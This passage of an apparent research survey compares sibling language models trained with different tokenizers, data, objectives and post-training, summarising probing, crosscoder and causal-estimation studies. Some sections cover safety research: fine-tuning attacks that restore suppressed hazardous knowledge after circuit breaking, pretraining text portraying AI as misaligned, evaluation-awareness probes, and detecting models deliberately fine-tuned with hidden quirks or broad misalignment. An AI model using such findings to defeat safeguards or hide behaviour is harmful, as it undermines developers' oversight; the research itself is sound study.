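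At each layer, von Rad and colleagues compared a model's activations for sentences and their translations, counting how often the two were each other's closest match. Each comparison stays within one model, so it doesn't require matching coordinates between siblings. In roughly the first half of the network, models with tokenizers for fewer languages scored much higher. The English–German models have 16 layers, numbered from 0. With the 419-language tokenizer, layer 13 was the first to match at least 90% of sentences. With tokenizers for progressively fewer languages, it was layer 12, 11 and then 10. In the later layers, scores were high with every tokenizer.

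The tokenizers for fewer languages also fit more text into the same number of tokens and produced better models, which might explain the result. Von Rad and colleagues therefore used 80 checkpoints to estimate the effect at equal model quality, and about three quarters of it remained.

They also tested whether the two languages used the same neurons for the same facts. For each fact, they found the 100 feed-forward neurons that mattered most in each language and set them to zero. They then computed

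(d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own),

where d_cross is the damage to the answer in one language from removing the other language's neurons, and d_own is the damage from removing its own. The b terms are the damage from removing neurons for a different fact. With the 419-language tokenizer, this ratio was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, it was 0.56 and 0.33, but for Chinese it hardly improved. A higher ratio doesn't always mean more sharing in absolute terms. For German, both kinds of damage shrank, and the ratio rose because damage from the language's own neurons shrank more.

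Despite these internal changes, the tokenizer had little effect on how much a model gained or lost from training on a second language. The average gain or loss for each of the four tokenizers was within half a percentage point of the overall average. Each configuration had only one seed, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. The internal effect is less likely to be noise because it appeared in all four language pairs, although not at every step between tokenizers.

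### How early layers put words together

One possible reason for the shift to earlier layers is that models have to assemble split words before they can use them. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes this process, called detokenization, in which early layers turn token embeddings into representations of concepts.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how Llama 2 7B assembles words from pieces. They artificially split words that normally form one token, such as "poor" into "po" and "or", and checked whether the activations late in the network matched those for the whole word. Attention in layer 1, counting from 0, carried information from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward block combined the two. When they patched this attention output from a successfully assembled word into a failed one, the failed run moved 53% of the way towards the successful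 word. In further patching experiments, the model had done most of the assembly by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six.

A tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces could therefore delay all processing that depends on whole words, which fits the results of von Rad and colleagues. Nobody has tested this link directly. Llama 2 was also rarely trained on these words in split form, whereas a sibling whose tokenizer always splits "poor" would have had much more training on the pieces. TokSuite's models could be used to test the link, since some keep words whole that others split.

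Across twelve existing models, the number of layers that assembly took correlated with how the model encodes position, not with its tokenizer. Assembly took 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding, which represents the distance between tokens, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position. These models differ in many other ways, so confirming the cause would require siblings that differ only in positional encoding.

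Researchers can also compare siblings by measuring how far a word's activations move when the word is split differently. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) does this for models trained with different schemes for splitting words at random. It averages the distance between the activations for a word's usual split and those for 50 random splits, over 1,000 common words. Each distance is measured within a single model, so this method doesn't require matched coordinates either.

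### Byte-level models

A byte-level model has to find words without a tokenizer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, gave a billion-parameter byte model strings of English words without spaces and asked it to copy them. In the middle layers, attention gathered on a few positions, often near the ends of words, and the model attended repeatedly to the same position while it copied several letters. It seemed to have collected information about each chunk of letters at one of these positions.

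Wang and colleagues then averaged the activations within each chunk, which made the sequence about four times shorter, and ran some layers on the shortened sequence without retraining the model. Running 7 of the 28 layers (21 to 27) this way left performance on several tasks close to normal. The same procedure badly damaged a subword model at almost every depth.

This suggests that the byte model had learned something like a tokenizer's units, but the two models differed in more than their tokenizers. The byte model also had extra embeddings for groups of neighbouring bytes, and for the first 30% of training it read and predicted four bytes at a time. Both could have encouraged it to form chunks. The averaging also wasn't equally severe, because it merged single letters in the byte model and pieces of words in the other.

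Forks of an existing model may eventually provide better pairs. *Bolmo* (2025) converts existing subword models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to work on bytes instead of training new ones from scratch. A converted model inherits much of what its parent learned, so comparing the two could show which layers change when the tokenizer is removed. However, the conversion also changes the architecture and adds further training, so a control would need the same architectural changes and extra training with the original tokenizer.

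## What do pairs trained on different data or objectives show?

A new tokenizer changes how a model receives its text, but the text and the task of predicting it can stay the same. Researchers have also trained siblings on different text or for a different task. An experiment on training objectives shows why it can be a mistake to attribute what the trained model represents to such a change.

### Probes after a meaningless objective

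Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained versions of BERT on the same 2.7 billion tokens with five different objectives. Two objectives made linguistic sense: filling in hidden words, as BERT normally does, and spotting words that were out of place. A third was to predict only the first character of each hidden word. A fourth was to predict the remainder when the sum of the hidden word's character codes is divided by 5. The fifth was to predict random labels, so there was nothing to learn.

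Alajrami and Aletras then trained probes to detect nine properties of a sentence from the activations. The table gives accuracy at the best layer for four of these properties. The last row comes from earlier work on an untrained BERT.

| Objective | Subject singular or plural | Verb tense | Top-level sentence structure | Neighbouring words swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words | 87.4% | 88.5% | 76.9% | 86.5% |
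| Out-of-place words | 88.7% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| First character | 88.9% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| Character-code remainder | 89.1% | 88.7% | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Random labels | 74.3% | 72.1% | 71.4% | 68.9% |
| Untrained | 67.4% | 63.8% | 55.2% | 50.1% |

The model that predicted remainders did slightly better on the probe for grammatical number than the model that filled in hidden words, so the probe score is not evidence that filling in hidden words in particular teaches a network grammatical number. Alajrami and Aletras suggest that training data and model size matter more.

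The remainder task still rewards much of what ordinary training does. Each word always has the same remainder, so a model that can narrow down the hidden word can also predict its remainder better. Only the random labels carry no information about the text, and the model trained on them scored far lower.

Even this contrast depends on model size. In an eight-layer version, the random-label model reached 84.3% on the subject's number, against 86.7% for the hidden-word model, and it scored highest of the five models on the object's number. Random labels can't teach grammar, so the probes, which were small neural networks trained on 100,000 sentences, may have learned much of the task themselves. Probing an untrained eight-layer model would show how well the probes can do when the model has learned nothing.

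The differences between siblings are more informative than their scores. The model trained to spot out-of-place words was best at detecting swapped words, a task that closely resembles its training. Gaps of one or two points mean less, because the three runs behind each average seem to be repeated probes of one pretrained model. The remainder model and the hidden-word model had similar probe scores but differed in usefulness, averaging 75.2 and 79.8 respectively after fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks.

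### Training on part of a grammar first

The order of the training data can also affect a network's internals. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings generated by artificial grammars, including one that imitates Python code. Some models trained only on the full grammar. Their siblings trained first on a subgrammar, a set of rules that generates one kind of component, for 10 or 20 epochs, and then on the full grammar for another 45. Both groups trained for the same total number of epochs and sentences, so the siblings that started with the subgrammar trained less on the full grammar.

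Schulz and colleagues tested whether an early phase of training on the subgrammar made independently trained models more alike. They trained models from 30 seeds per condition and calculated CKA for all 435 pairs within each condition. In two-layer models, 20 epochs on the subgrammar raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.249 to 0.303, even though the test strings came from the full grammar. Ten epochs had a smaller effect (0.258 to 0.281). The feed-forward blocks did not become more alike, and after 20 epochs they were slightly less alike than without the early phase.

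In four-layer models, 10 epochs of training raised the attention score from 0.249 to 0.323. That is a 30% increase, but the paper's table lists it as 8.3%, so at least one of the figures is wrong and the size of the effect is uncertain.

The early phase lowered the final loss only in the two-layer models. Schulz and colleagues interpret this as a benefit for models that are very small relative to the grammar. But according to the configurations they list, the four-layer model has roughly a third as many parameters as the two-layer model, because its residual stream is 8 wide instead of 20. The loss result may therefore depend on depth or width rather than overall size. Either way, a treatment can change how similar the internals are across seeds without improving prediction.

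In the attention layers of two-layer models, strings from the subgrammar had more similar activations to one another when training included the early phase (an average cosine similarity of 0.743) than when it did not (0.660). Strings that contained nothing from the subgrammar also clustered more tightly. The models with the early phase seem to have kept the two kinds of string further apart. Any easy first phase might push different seeds towards similar solutions, so siblings that start on an unrelated simple grammar would be a useful control.

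### Knowledge never learned and knowledge suppressed later

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering out text on dangerous biology. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This later form of training pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original directions. Researchers can therefore compare a model that never learned the material with one that learned it before its developers suppressed it.

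The two kinds of model performed similarly on ordinary tests. Both did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about the hazardous topic but kept nearly all their general ability. When the test scored each possible answer separately, so that models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models performed at chance.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models and the circuit-broken model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the topic. The circuit-broken model's scores soon recovered, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Since the filtered models learned nothing relevant from the same articles, the circuit-broken model must still have had the knowledge in its weights before the fine-tuning.

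Fine-tuning on the hazardous text itself is harder to interpret, since that text can teach a model the facts from scratch as well as restore its access to facts it had already learned. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards. The variation O'Brien and colleagues report comes from repeated attacks, so it doesn't show how much the result would change with another pretraining seed.

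When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, filtered models could use it to answer questions on the topic, but circuit breaking impaired this ability. Filtering had removed particular facts but left the models able to use new ones, whereas circuit breaking disrupted processing of the whole topic.

O'Brien and colleagues leave open what the two kinds of ignorance look like inside the network and offer their models for studying this question. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study a similar problem in two-layer networks whose weights can be read directly. They examine whether unlearning methods remove a concept or only stop the network from expressing it, and describe how the knowledge can persist and resurface.

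How a model arranges its knowledge also affects how cleanly developers can remove some of it later. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and three unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models that kept the unwanted knowledge more separate from other knowledge had a better trade-off between forgetting that knowledge and retaining the rest.

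### Text about AI systems

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier studies had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), however, found that filtering can affect at least one tendency. It compared models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. A model trained without discussion of AI in either stage showed less misaligned behaviour than an unfiltered sibling.

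Two other siblings trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which portrayed AI systems as misaligned for one sibling and well behaved for the other. The documents about well-behaved systems greatly reduced misalignment, far more than filtering did. Comparing these two siblings is fairest because both trained on the same amount of synthetic text. A comparison with the unfiltered model also includes any effect of adding synthetic documents.

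These findings about behaviour don't show whether the models learned different concepts of an AI system or the same concept linked to different behaviour. Researchers could investigate this with the method of *Double Trouble*, measuring where "AI assistant" falls between "honest" and "deceptive" in each sibling and whether the siblings differ more than two models trained with different seeds.

### What fills the gap

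When researchers remove text but keep the length of training the same, other text must replace it. If the removed text made up a share r of the corpus and the rest expands evenly, every remaining source grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r). For example, if biology makes up 10% of a corpus and code 20%, removing the biology raises code to 22.2%. If the filtered sibling then has more neurons that respond to code, the extra code may be the reason.

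The measured effect is therefore always that of training on the removed text instead of its replacement:

effect = E[y | removed text A kept] − E[y | A replaced by R]

When one model in a pair is trained without certain text, the result of the comparison can depend on what replaces that text. This problem affects the Pythia models trained on deduplicated text, because a partial second pass over the corpus replaced the removed duplicates.

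*Deep Ignorance* used more than one solution. All the filtered models trained for slightly more than one pass over their data to reach 550 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion tokens, the stronger filter removed every document with at least two suspicious keywords, or 9.36% of the total. The weaker filter sent these documents to a classifier, which flagged only 4.96% of the total as hazardous. The classifier therefore passed nearly half of what the stronger filter removed at this stage, and much of that was probably ordinary science. Under the weaker filter, documents that contained the keywords but passed the classifier replaced the hazardous ones, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same.

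For studying the effect of the hazardous facts themselves, the ideal replacement text would match the removed text in subject, style and difficulty, and be equally new to the model. A developer deciding whether to filter would do better to use whatever text would fill the gap in practice. A placebo filter could help in both cases. It would remove the same amount of harmless science and fill the gap in the same way, so any change it produced couldn't come from losing the hazardous facts.

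### Do small data comparisons hold at larger scale?

Testing several replacements takes several training runs, which most groups can afford only with small models. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how often comparisons between small models agree with comparisons between larger ones. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Some of the corpora differ in a single choice, such as whether they include code or Reddit posts. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per parameter, but stopped the extra seeds early for models below 1 billion parameters.

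The 25 corpora form 300 pairs. For each pair, Magnusson and colleagues checked whether the corpus that produced the better model at a small size also did so at 1 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds. Results from models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2% of the compute, correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the remaining 20% are probably real reversals, in which one corpus overtakes another as models grow. Others are near ties that no small experiment could settle. For some corpora, accuracy at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across seeds. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the trends cross, but found it hard to distinguish real crossings from noise. With the same compute, eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better than ranking the corpora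 at one size.

The reliability of these predictions varied greatly between tests. Very small models could rank the corpora on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings beat chance only close to the full compute. Prediction worked best when scores differed widely between corpora or varied little between seeds. On two programming tests, small models solved too few problems for their accuracy to be useful, but the probability they gave to the correct solution predicted the ranking about 80% of the time.

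DataDecide measured only behaviour, so the 80% doesn't necessarily apply to internals. But anyone can use its models to repeat the test with an internal measure by ranking the 25 corpora at 150 million and again at 1 billion parameters. The programming results suggest using a continuous measure, such as a neuron's average correlation with its best match in another seed, rather than counting the neurons above a cutoff.

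### Ten experiments in one training run

Another way to save compute is to make several changes to the same training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, for 100,000 steps with ten experiments inserted. The original model was the untreated sibling. One experiment added facts about invented people and things, and another added answers to benchmark questions. The experiments changed only 1.8% of the 210 billion training tokens. The two models had similar accuracy, 55.15% and 55.51%, on 10,000 questions that the experiments didn't touch.

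Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i when the training run includes the set of experiments S. The effect of experiment i should be Yᵢ({i}) − Yᵢ(∅), but the single run provides

τ̂ᵢ = Yᵢ(all ten) − Yᵢ(∅).

The two agree, apart from random variation, if no experiment affects another's outcome, meaning that Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T) for every set T of other experiments.

Bordt and Pawelczyk tested whether their experiments interfered with one another by briefly training an existing checkpoint on one experiment's data at a time and measuring the outcomes of the others. To check the method, they also applied it to benchmarks they expected to interact. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC Challenge by 6.2 percentage points, so the method can detect interference. They found no interference among their own experiments, although one of the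 ten didn't suit the test. The method could still miss interactions that build up slowly over a full training run.

They also repeated five experiments from earlier work that had used separate runs, and got similar results each time. For example, benchmark answers that appeared four times in the training data inflated accuracy by about 1 point, and answers that appeared 144 times inflated it by 19.

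This design suits internal outcomes specific to one experiment, such as the layer where a probe can first identify an invented person. It can't be used to attribute a change in the overall share of interpretable neurons to any one experiment, because all ten act on the same network. The experiments also share a training run, so an unusual run could distort several results together, and a second seed would repeat all ten at once.

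### Difference-in-differences

Sometimes a single training run is enough, because the model trains on different sequences at different times. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* uses this to estimate how much training on a sequence raises the probability that a model gives it. That probability also rises as the model gets better at text in general, so the paper measures the general improvement separately, using sequences the model never trains on.

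Let Ȳ_c(g) be the average log-probability, at checkpoint c, of sequences that the model trains on at step g. Let Ȳ_c(∞) be the same average for held-out sequences. The difference-in-differences estimate is

τ̂(g, c) = [Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

Suppose the average log-probability of some sequences rises from −5,100 to −5,060 when the model trains on them, while that of held-out sequences rises from −5,110 to −5,085. The gains are 40 and 25 nats, so the estimated memorisation is 15 nats. The two groups can start at different levels, but the estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first group would have improved as much as the held-out group if the model hadn't trained on it. It also assumes that training on the sequences has no effect before it happens.

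In the deduplicated Pythia models, the method showed that larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. The 70M model had no lasting memorisation. In the 25,000 steps after memorising a text, the larger models forgot part of it, and then the forgetting levelled off. At the end of the first pass, the models best remembered the text they had seen most recently. Results from the 410M model predicted those of the 12B model well. These estimates describe the specific models that EleutherAI trained, whereas retraining with and without a sequence would give an average across models trained with the same recipe.

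The method also assumes that training on the treated sequences does not affect the untreated ones. If the training data include a near-copy of a held-out sequence, training raises the probability of both, and the subtraction removes part of the real effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk provide evidence of such spillover. In one of their experiments, the model reproduced 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although it had never seen them in that exact form. Using deduplicated text reduces the problem. Similar interference limits the comparison of subwords on either side of a tokenizer's vocabulary cutoff.

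### Adjusting for data nobody changed

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) is an observational study of whether BERT-like models answer factual questions by choosing the word that most often appears near the subject. For instance, "Safari" appears with "Apple" in 269 sentences of the training data and with "Google" in 256. A model that relies on such counts may answer "Apple" whatever the sentence says about Safari.

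Pairs that often appear together differ from other pairs in many ways, so Elazar and colleagues drew a graph of the causes they considered relevant and adjusted for the confounders Z that it implied:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here, do(X) means setting X by intervention. The formula compares cases with the same value of Z, then averages over the values of Z. Elazar and colleagues also compared each subject's most frequent partner with its next most frequent one. They estimated that being the most frequent partner made BERT-base 18.5 percentage points more likely to predict a word. Being the word that appeared most often with a particular phrasing added 12.4 points, and having the exact sentence in the training data added only 3.0.

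These numbers are causal effects only if the graph includes every common cause, which the data can't confirm. Apple and Safari appear together partly because many sentences describe Apple as the maker of Safari. A model might answer "Apple" because of what those sentences mean, even if their number made no difference. Elazar and colleagues included sentences about other relationships, such as "Safari was sold to", to reduce this problem, but the meaning of the training text could still influence those answers.

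The other two designs depend less on knowing every cause. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose which text to insert, and in Pythia a random shuffle determined when the model trained on each sequence. Inserting text could also test Elazar and colleagues' estimate. Researchers could invent companies and products, randomly decide how often each pair appears together, and keep the stated facts the same. Any preference for the more frequent partner would then come from the co-occurrence counts.

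## What does post-training change inside a model?

Developers often release both a base model and the assistant they made from it. The two form a fork, so researchers can usually compare their activations without first matching the models' parts.

The pair is much less useful for identifying why the base model and the assistant differ, because post-training changes several things at once and any of them could be the cause. The data, the objective and the amount of training all change during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning (RL). The model also learns a chat template, a fixed format in which special markers separate the user's messages from the replies.

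The chat template can also distort the measurement. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, and measured how well they separated the two with d′, which is 0 at chance. On textbook summaries, the base version of Gemma 3 12B scored 1.64 with a plain prompt, and the assistant version scored 0.27 with its chat template. The assistant scored 0.68 with the plain prompt, so about 30% of the apparent drop (0.41 of 1.37) came from the change of prompt.

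### Following a model through its stages

Laubrock compared six base models with their final assistants on the same plain prompt. The d′ score, which measures how well the models told human from AI texts, fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across model families. Yet linear probes separated the two kinds of text well in every model. Post-training seems to have changed how the models used this information to answer more than whether they had it. The information was simple, since a classifier that only counted words did at least as well as the probes.

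Releases that include a checkpoint after every stage show when the change happened. On the textbook summaries, d′ for Olmo 2 7B fell from −0.12 to −0.50 during SFT, then stayed at −0.46 after DPO and −0.44 after RL. Apertus, another fully open model, went through RL before DPO, but its d′ also fell during SFT, from 0.43 to −0.04, and then hardly moved. Olmo 3 mostly followed the same pattern. One exception was its Instruct version, whose d′ on short chat messages fell only during DPO, from −0.09 to −0.30.

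*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found similar timing in Olmo 2 7B's recall of information from the prompt. In 400 attempts, the base model failed 194 times, the SFT model 58 times, and the models from the two later stages 49 and 48 times. The accuracy of a probe reading the same information from the activations also rose during SFT, from 78.7% to 95.3%, and then levelled off.

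Because neighbouring stages share coordinates, researchers can also compare the directions that probes learn at each stage. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does this for Olmo 3 with a probe for whether the model is being tested. Laubrock cites evidence from one model's checkpoints that such a representation already exists in the base model and that SFT amplifies it.

SFT may look so influential partly because it comes first. If DPO came first, it might produce some of the same changes, leaving fewer for SFT to make. Olmo 3 includes RL-Zero models, which skip SFT and apply RL directly to the base model. *Decodable In-Context State* followed one of them through 2,400 steps of training on code. The model's recall in one condition fell from 59% to 51%, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint showed no clear trend. RL without SFT can therefore change what a model does with information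 in its prompt, though the lack of a clear trend in the probe results doesn't prove that the representation stayed the same.

Comparing stage checkpoints can't separate the effects of the SFT data from those of the SFT objective. To separate them, Laubrock fine-tuned the Olmo 2 7B base model on 20,000 conversations under five conditions, with three seeds each. One condition added nothing to the conversations. The other four added about 2,000 short judgements of news articles, with correct authorship labels, labels based on the text's formality, random labels, or answers to an unrelated question. The unrelated question served as a placebo, since it gave the model practice at judging texts without teaching it about authorship.

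The correct labels improved answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages. On the chats, the answers followed a probe that Laubrock had trained on news in the base model, and the features that mark AI writing in news pointed to the wrong answer. Probes on the texts themselves changed little. A small part of the SFT data had changed how the model used a representation it already had.

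### How far apart are two runs of the same training?

Most comparisons of a base model and an assistant include one post-training run, so they can't show whether a second run would change the same things. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, repeated the post-training of Qwen3-1.7B several times with different seeds. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base model to find which dictionary entries in layer 14 were active together with which entries in layer 22. For each model, they kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models with link sets A and B is

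D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

or the share of all their links that only one of them has.

| Training | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| RL, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

The SFT runs were closer to one another than to the base model, so they had moved partly in the same direction. They still differed from each other by more than half their distance from the base, and someone who studied only one run would attribute all of that distance to SFT. The change from DPO was about as large as variation between reruns could produce, and the change from RL was within that range.

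RL raised accuracy on its training task, calling software functions, by 36 percentage points, but Chen and colleagues measured the links on general text, so their result doesn't show that RL left the model unchanged. The comparison of SFT with DPO is also confounded by the learning rate, which was ten times lower for DPO.

The number of reruns limits how strong this evidence can be. If post-training had no effect beyond run-to-run noise, the base model would behave like one more run, and with k reruns, each of the k + 1 models would be equally likely to be the farthest from the rest. The p-value therefore can't be lower than 1/(k + 1), however far the base is from the reruns. With four reruns, the minimum is 1/5. A later set of 20 SFT runs, all farther from the base than from one another, reached 1/21.

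Two further controls changed conclusions. The first was a comparison with the base model, where the most connected 1% of active entries already received 42.7% of the total link weight. The very large share they received in the RL-trained model is therefore not by itself evidence of an effect of RL. The second control was the type of GPU. Rebuilding a model's links on a different type of GPU changed them about as much as retraining with a new seed, so Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim about the number of DPO steps.

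### How a crosscoder works

An SAE trained on the base model describes the assistant only in terms of directions found in the base model. To look for directions that exist in only one of the models, researchers use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined the method using Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

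The researcher runs the same text through both models and records their activations at the same layer, hᴮ for the base model and hᶜ for the chat model. The encoder takes both vectors and gives each dictionary entry j a single strength fⱼ, which is zero for most entries on any given token. Each entry has two directions, dⱼᴮ and dⱼᶜ, and the crosscoder uses them to rebuild the two activations (the b terms are constants):

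ĥᴮ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᴮ + bᴮ

ĥᶜ = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼᶜ + bᶜ

Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the number of active entries low:

L = ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + ‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼᴮ‖ + ‖dⱼᶜ‖)

The last term is called an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight. If an entry helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, the penalty should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore label entries by comparing the lengths of their two directions:

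Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼᶜ‖ − ‖dⱼᴮ‖) / max(‖dⱼᶜ‖, ‖dⱼᴮ‖)]

The score is 1 if the base direction has length zero, 0.5 if the two directions are equally long, and 0 if the chat direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call an entry chat-only if it scores at least 0.9 and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a concept from the base model look chat-only. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose an entry always has a strength of 1, λ is 2, and the concept's true contribution has length 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model. For a direction of length d, the loss in the chat model is (3 − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = 2. The loss in the base model is (1 − d)² + 2d, which is lowest at d = 0, so the entry scores 1 and counts as chat-only. The true lengths would give a score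 of about 0.83, which is below the cutoff.

The other problem, latent decoupling, can occur even if the concept is equally strong in both models. Suppose its direction has length 3 in each. One shared entry adds 3 + 3 = 6 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). A chat-only entry and a base-only entry that always fire together add the same amount. Because the loss is the same either way, the crosscoder may split one shared concept into two apparently model-specific ones.

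To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only entry's chat direction was present in the base model's activations. They chose the factor β that makes β fⱼ dⱼᶜ fit those activations best, did the same for the chat model, and divided the first factor by the second. A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They then calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. The concept shows up in the missed part after shrinkage and in the rebuilt part after decoupling, because in decoupling other entries supply it.

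Most of the 3,176 entries that the L1 crosscoder labelled chat-only failed this test. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest entries in each batch of text. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful base direction to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two entries, because they would take up two of the limited places. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the test.

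### Do the chat-only entries matter?

An entry can be specific to the chat model without affecting its answers. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding a set S of entries to the base model's activation,

h = hᴮ + Σ fⱼ dⱼᶜ (summed over the entries in S),

and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the next-token probabilities were from those of the real chat model, using KL divergence.

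They ranked the 3,176 BatchTopK entries with the highest Δ scores and tested each half. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, Δ scores did not predict which entries mattered. With either crosscoder, adding every entry closed 78% of the gap near the start of replies but only 59% over whole replies. Much of the difference therefore remains in what the crosscoders failed to reconstruct.

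Many of the chat-only entries are easy to describe. One scored 57 on the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model's own experience. Others respond to false statements or to particular reasons for refusing a request.

About 40% of the entries fire mainly on the markers of the chat template. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, closed as much of the gap as the better half of the entries did, or slightly more. Giving both models plain text removes a hidden difference, but it also removes the tokens where much of the assistant's behaviour arises. A comparison on plain text therefore estimates how much post-training changed the model's handling of ordinary text, which may be much less than the change a user of the assistant encounters.

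Even a genuine chat-only entry may not represent a new concept. A crosscoder gives each entry a single strength that both models share. If the chat model begins to use an old direction in new situations, the crosscoder may need a separate entry for those situations, and Minder and colleagues cannot distinguish such an entry from one for a new direction.

### SFT and RL from the same base model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided the fixed order of stages by training an SFT model and an RL model on the same dataset from each of two base models. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, both methods raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 40% to about 70%. But on everyday reasoning questions, the SFT model's accuracy fell from 77.6% to 30.1%, while the RL model's fell only to 76.1%.

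Shi and colleagues also trained a single crosscoder on all three models, with three directions per entry, because separate crosscoders for each trained model would have different dictionaries. In their pairwise crosscoders, most entries were shared with the base model. SFT quickly added many specialised entries that then remained stable, whereas RL made fewer changes but kept making them throughout training.

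Their crosscoders use the L1 penalty, which can mislabel shared concepts as specific to one model, so some of the SFT-specific entries may be shared. The penalty was the same for both trained models, so the difference between their counts is more reliable than either count alone. The study didn't compare this difference with the one between two SFT runs, but the result agrees with the larger and more reproducible shift that Chen and colleagues found for SFT.

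The two models share a dataset but train on different text. SFT uses complete solutions from a teacher model, while RL uses the model's own attempts and rewards correct answers. The specialised entries might therefore reflect the teacher's style of reasoning more than SFT itself. A third sibling, fine-tuned on the base model's own correct solutions, would help separate the effect of the teacher's style from that of SFT.

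### Small changes on purpose

A crosscoder can also miss real changes. If fine-tuning teaches one narrow habit, an entry for it improves the reconstruction only rarely, and common shared concepts take the limited places. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that rewards rebuilding the difference between the models (here C is any fine-tuned model):

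L_Δ = ‖(hᶜ − hᴮ) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼᶜ − dⱼᴮ)‖²

The researchers reserved 20% of the dictionary for shared concepts and left those entries out of the sum used to explain the difference between the models, so only the remaining entries could account for it. To make small changes more visible, they had each model answer half of 200,000 general prompts, then ran both models on all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers contain traces of its training even when the prompts are unrelated to it.

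Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Some treated false claims as true, one gave hints about a secret word, and one had acquired a preference through subliminal learning. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow data such as risky financial advice. For each model, they picked the three entries most specific to it and added or subtracted those entries' directions while the model answered unrelated questions.

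In every group of models, the new method yielded entries that changed the trained behaviour in this way, while earlier crosscoders yielded none with comparable effects. One entry in the subliminal-learning model responded to cats together with numbers. The new method worked better than other SAE-based methods and about as well as simply examining activation differences.

Simple subtraction can do so well because narrow fine-tuning leaves an obvious mark. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) separately showed that the difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text is enough to identify the subject of the fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues note that mixing ordinary pretraining text into that data largely removes the mark. The ten models are therefore probably easier cases than a commercial assistant, which is trained on many subjects at once. Their great advantage as a test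 is that researchers know the right answer.

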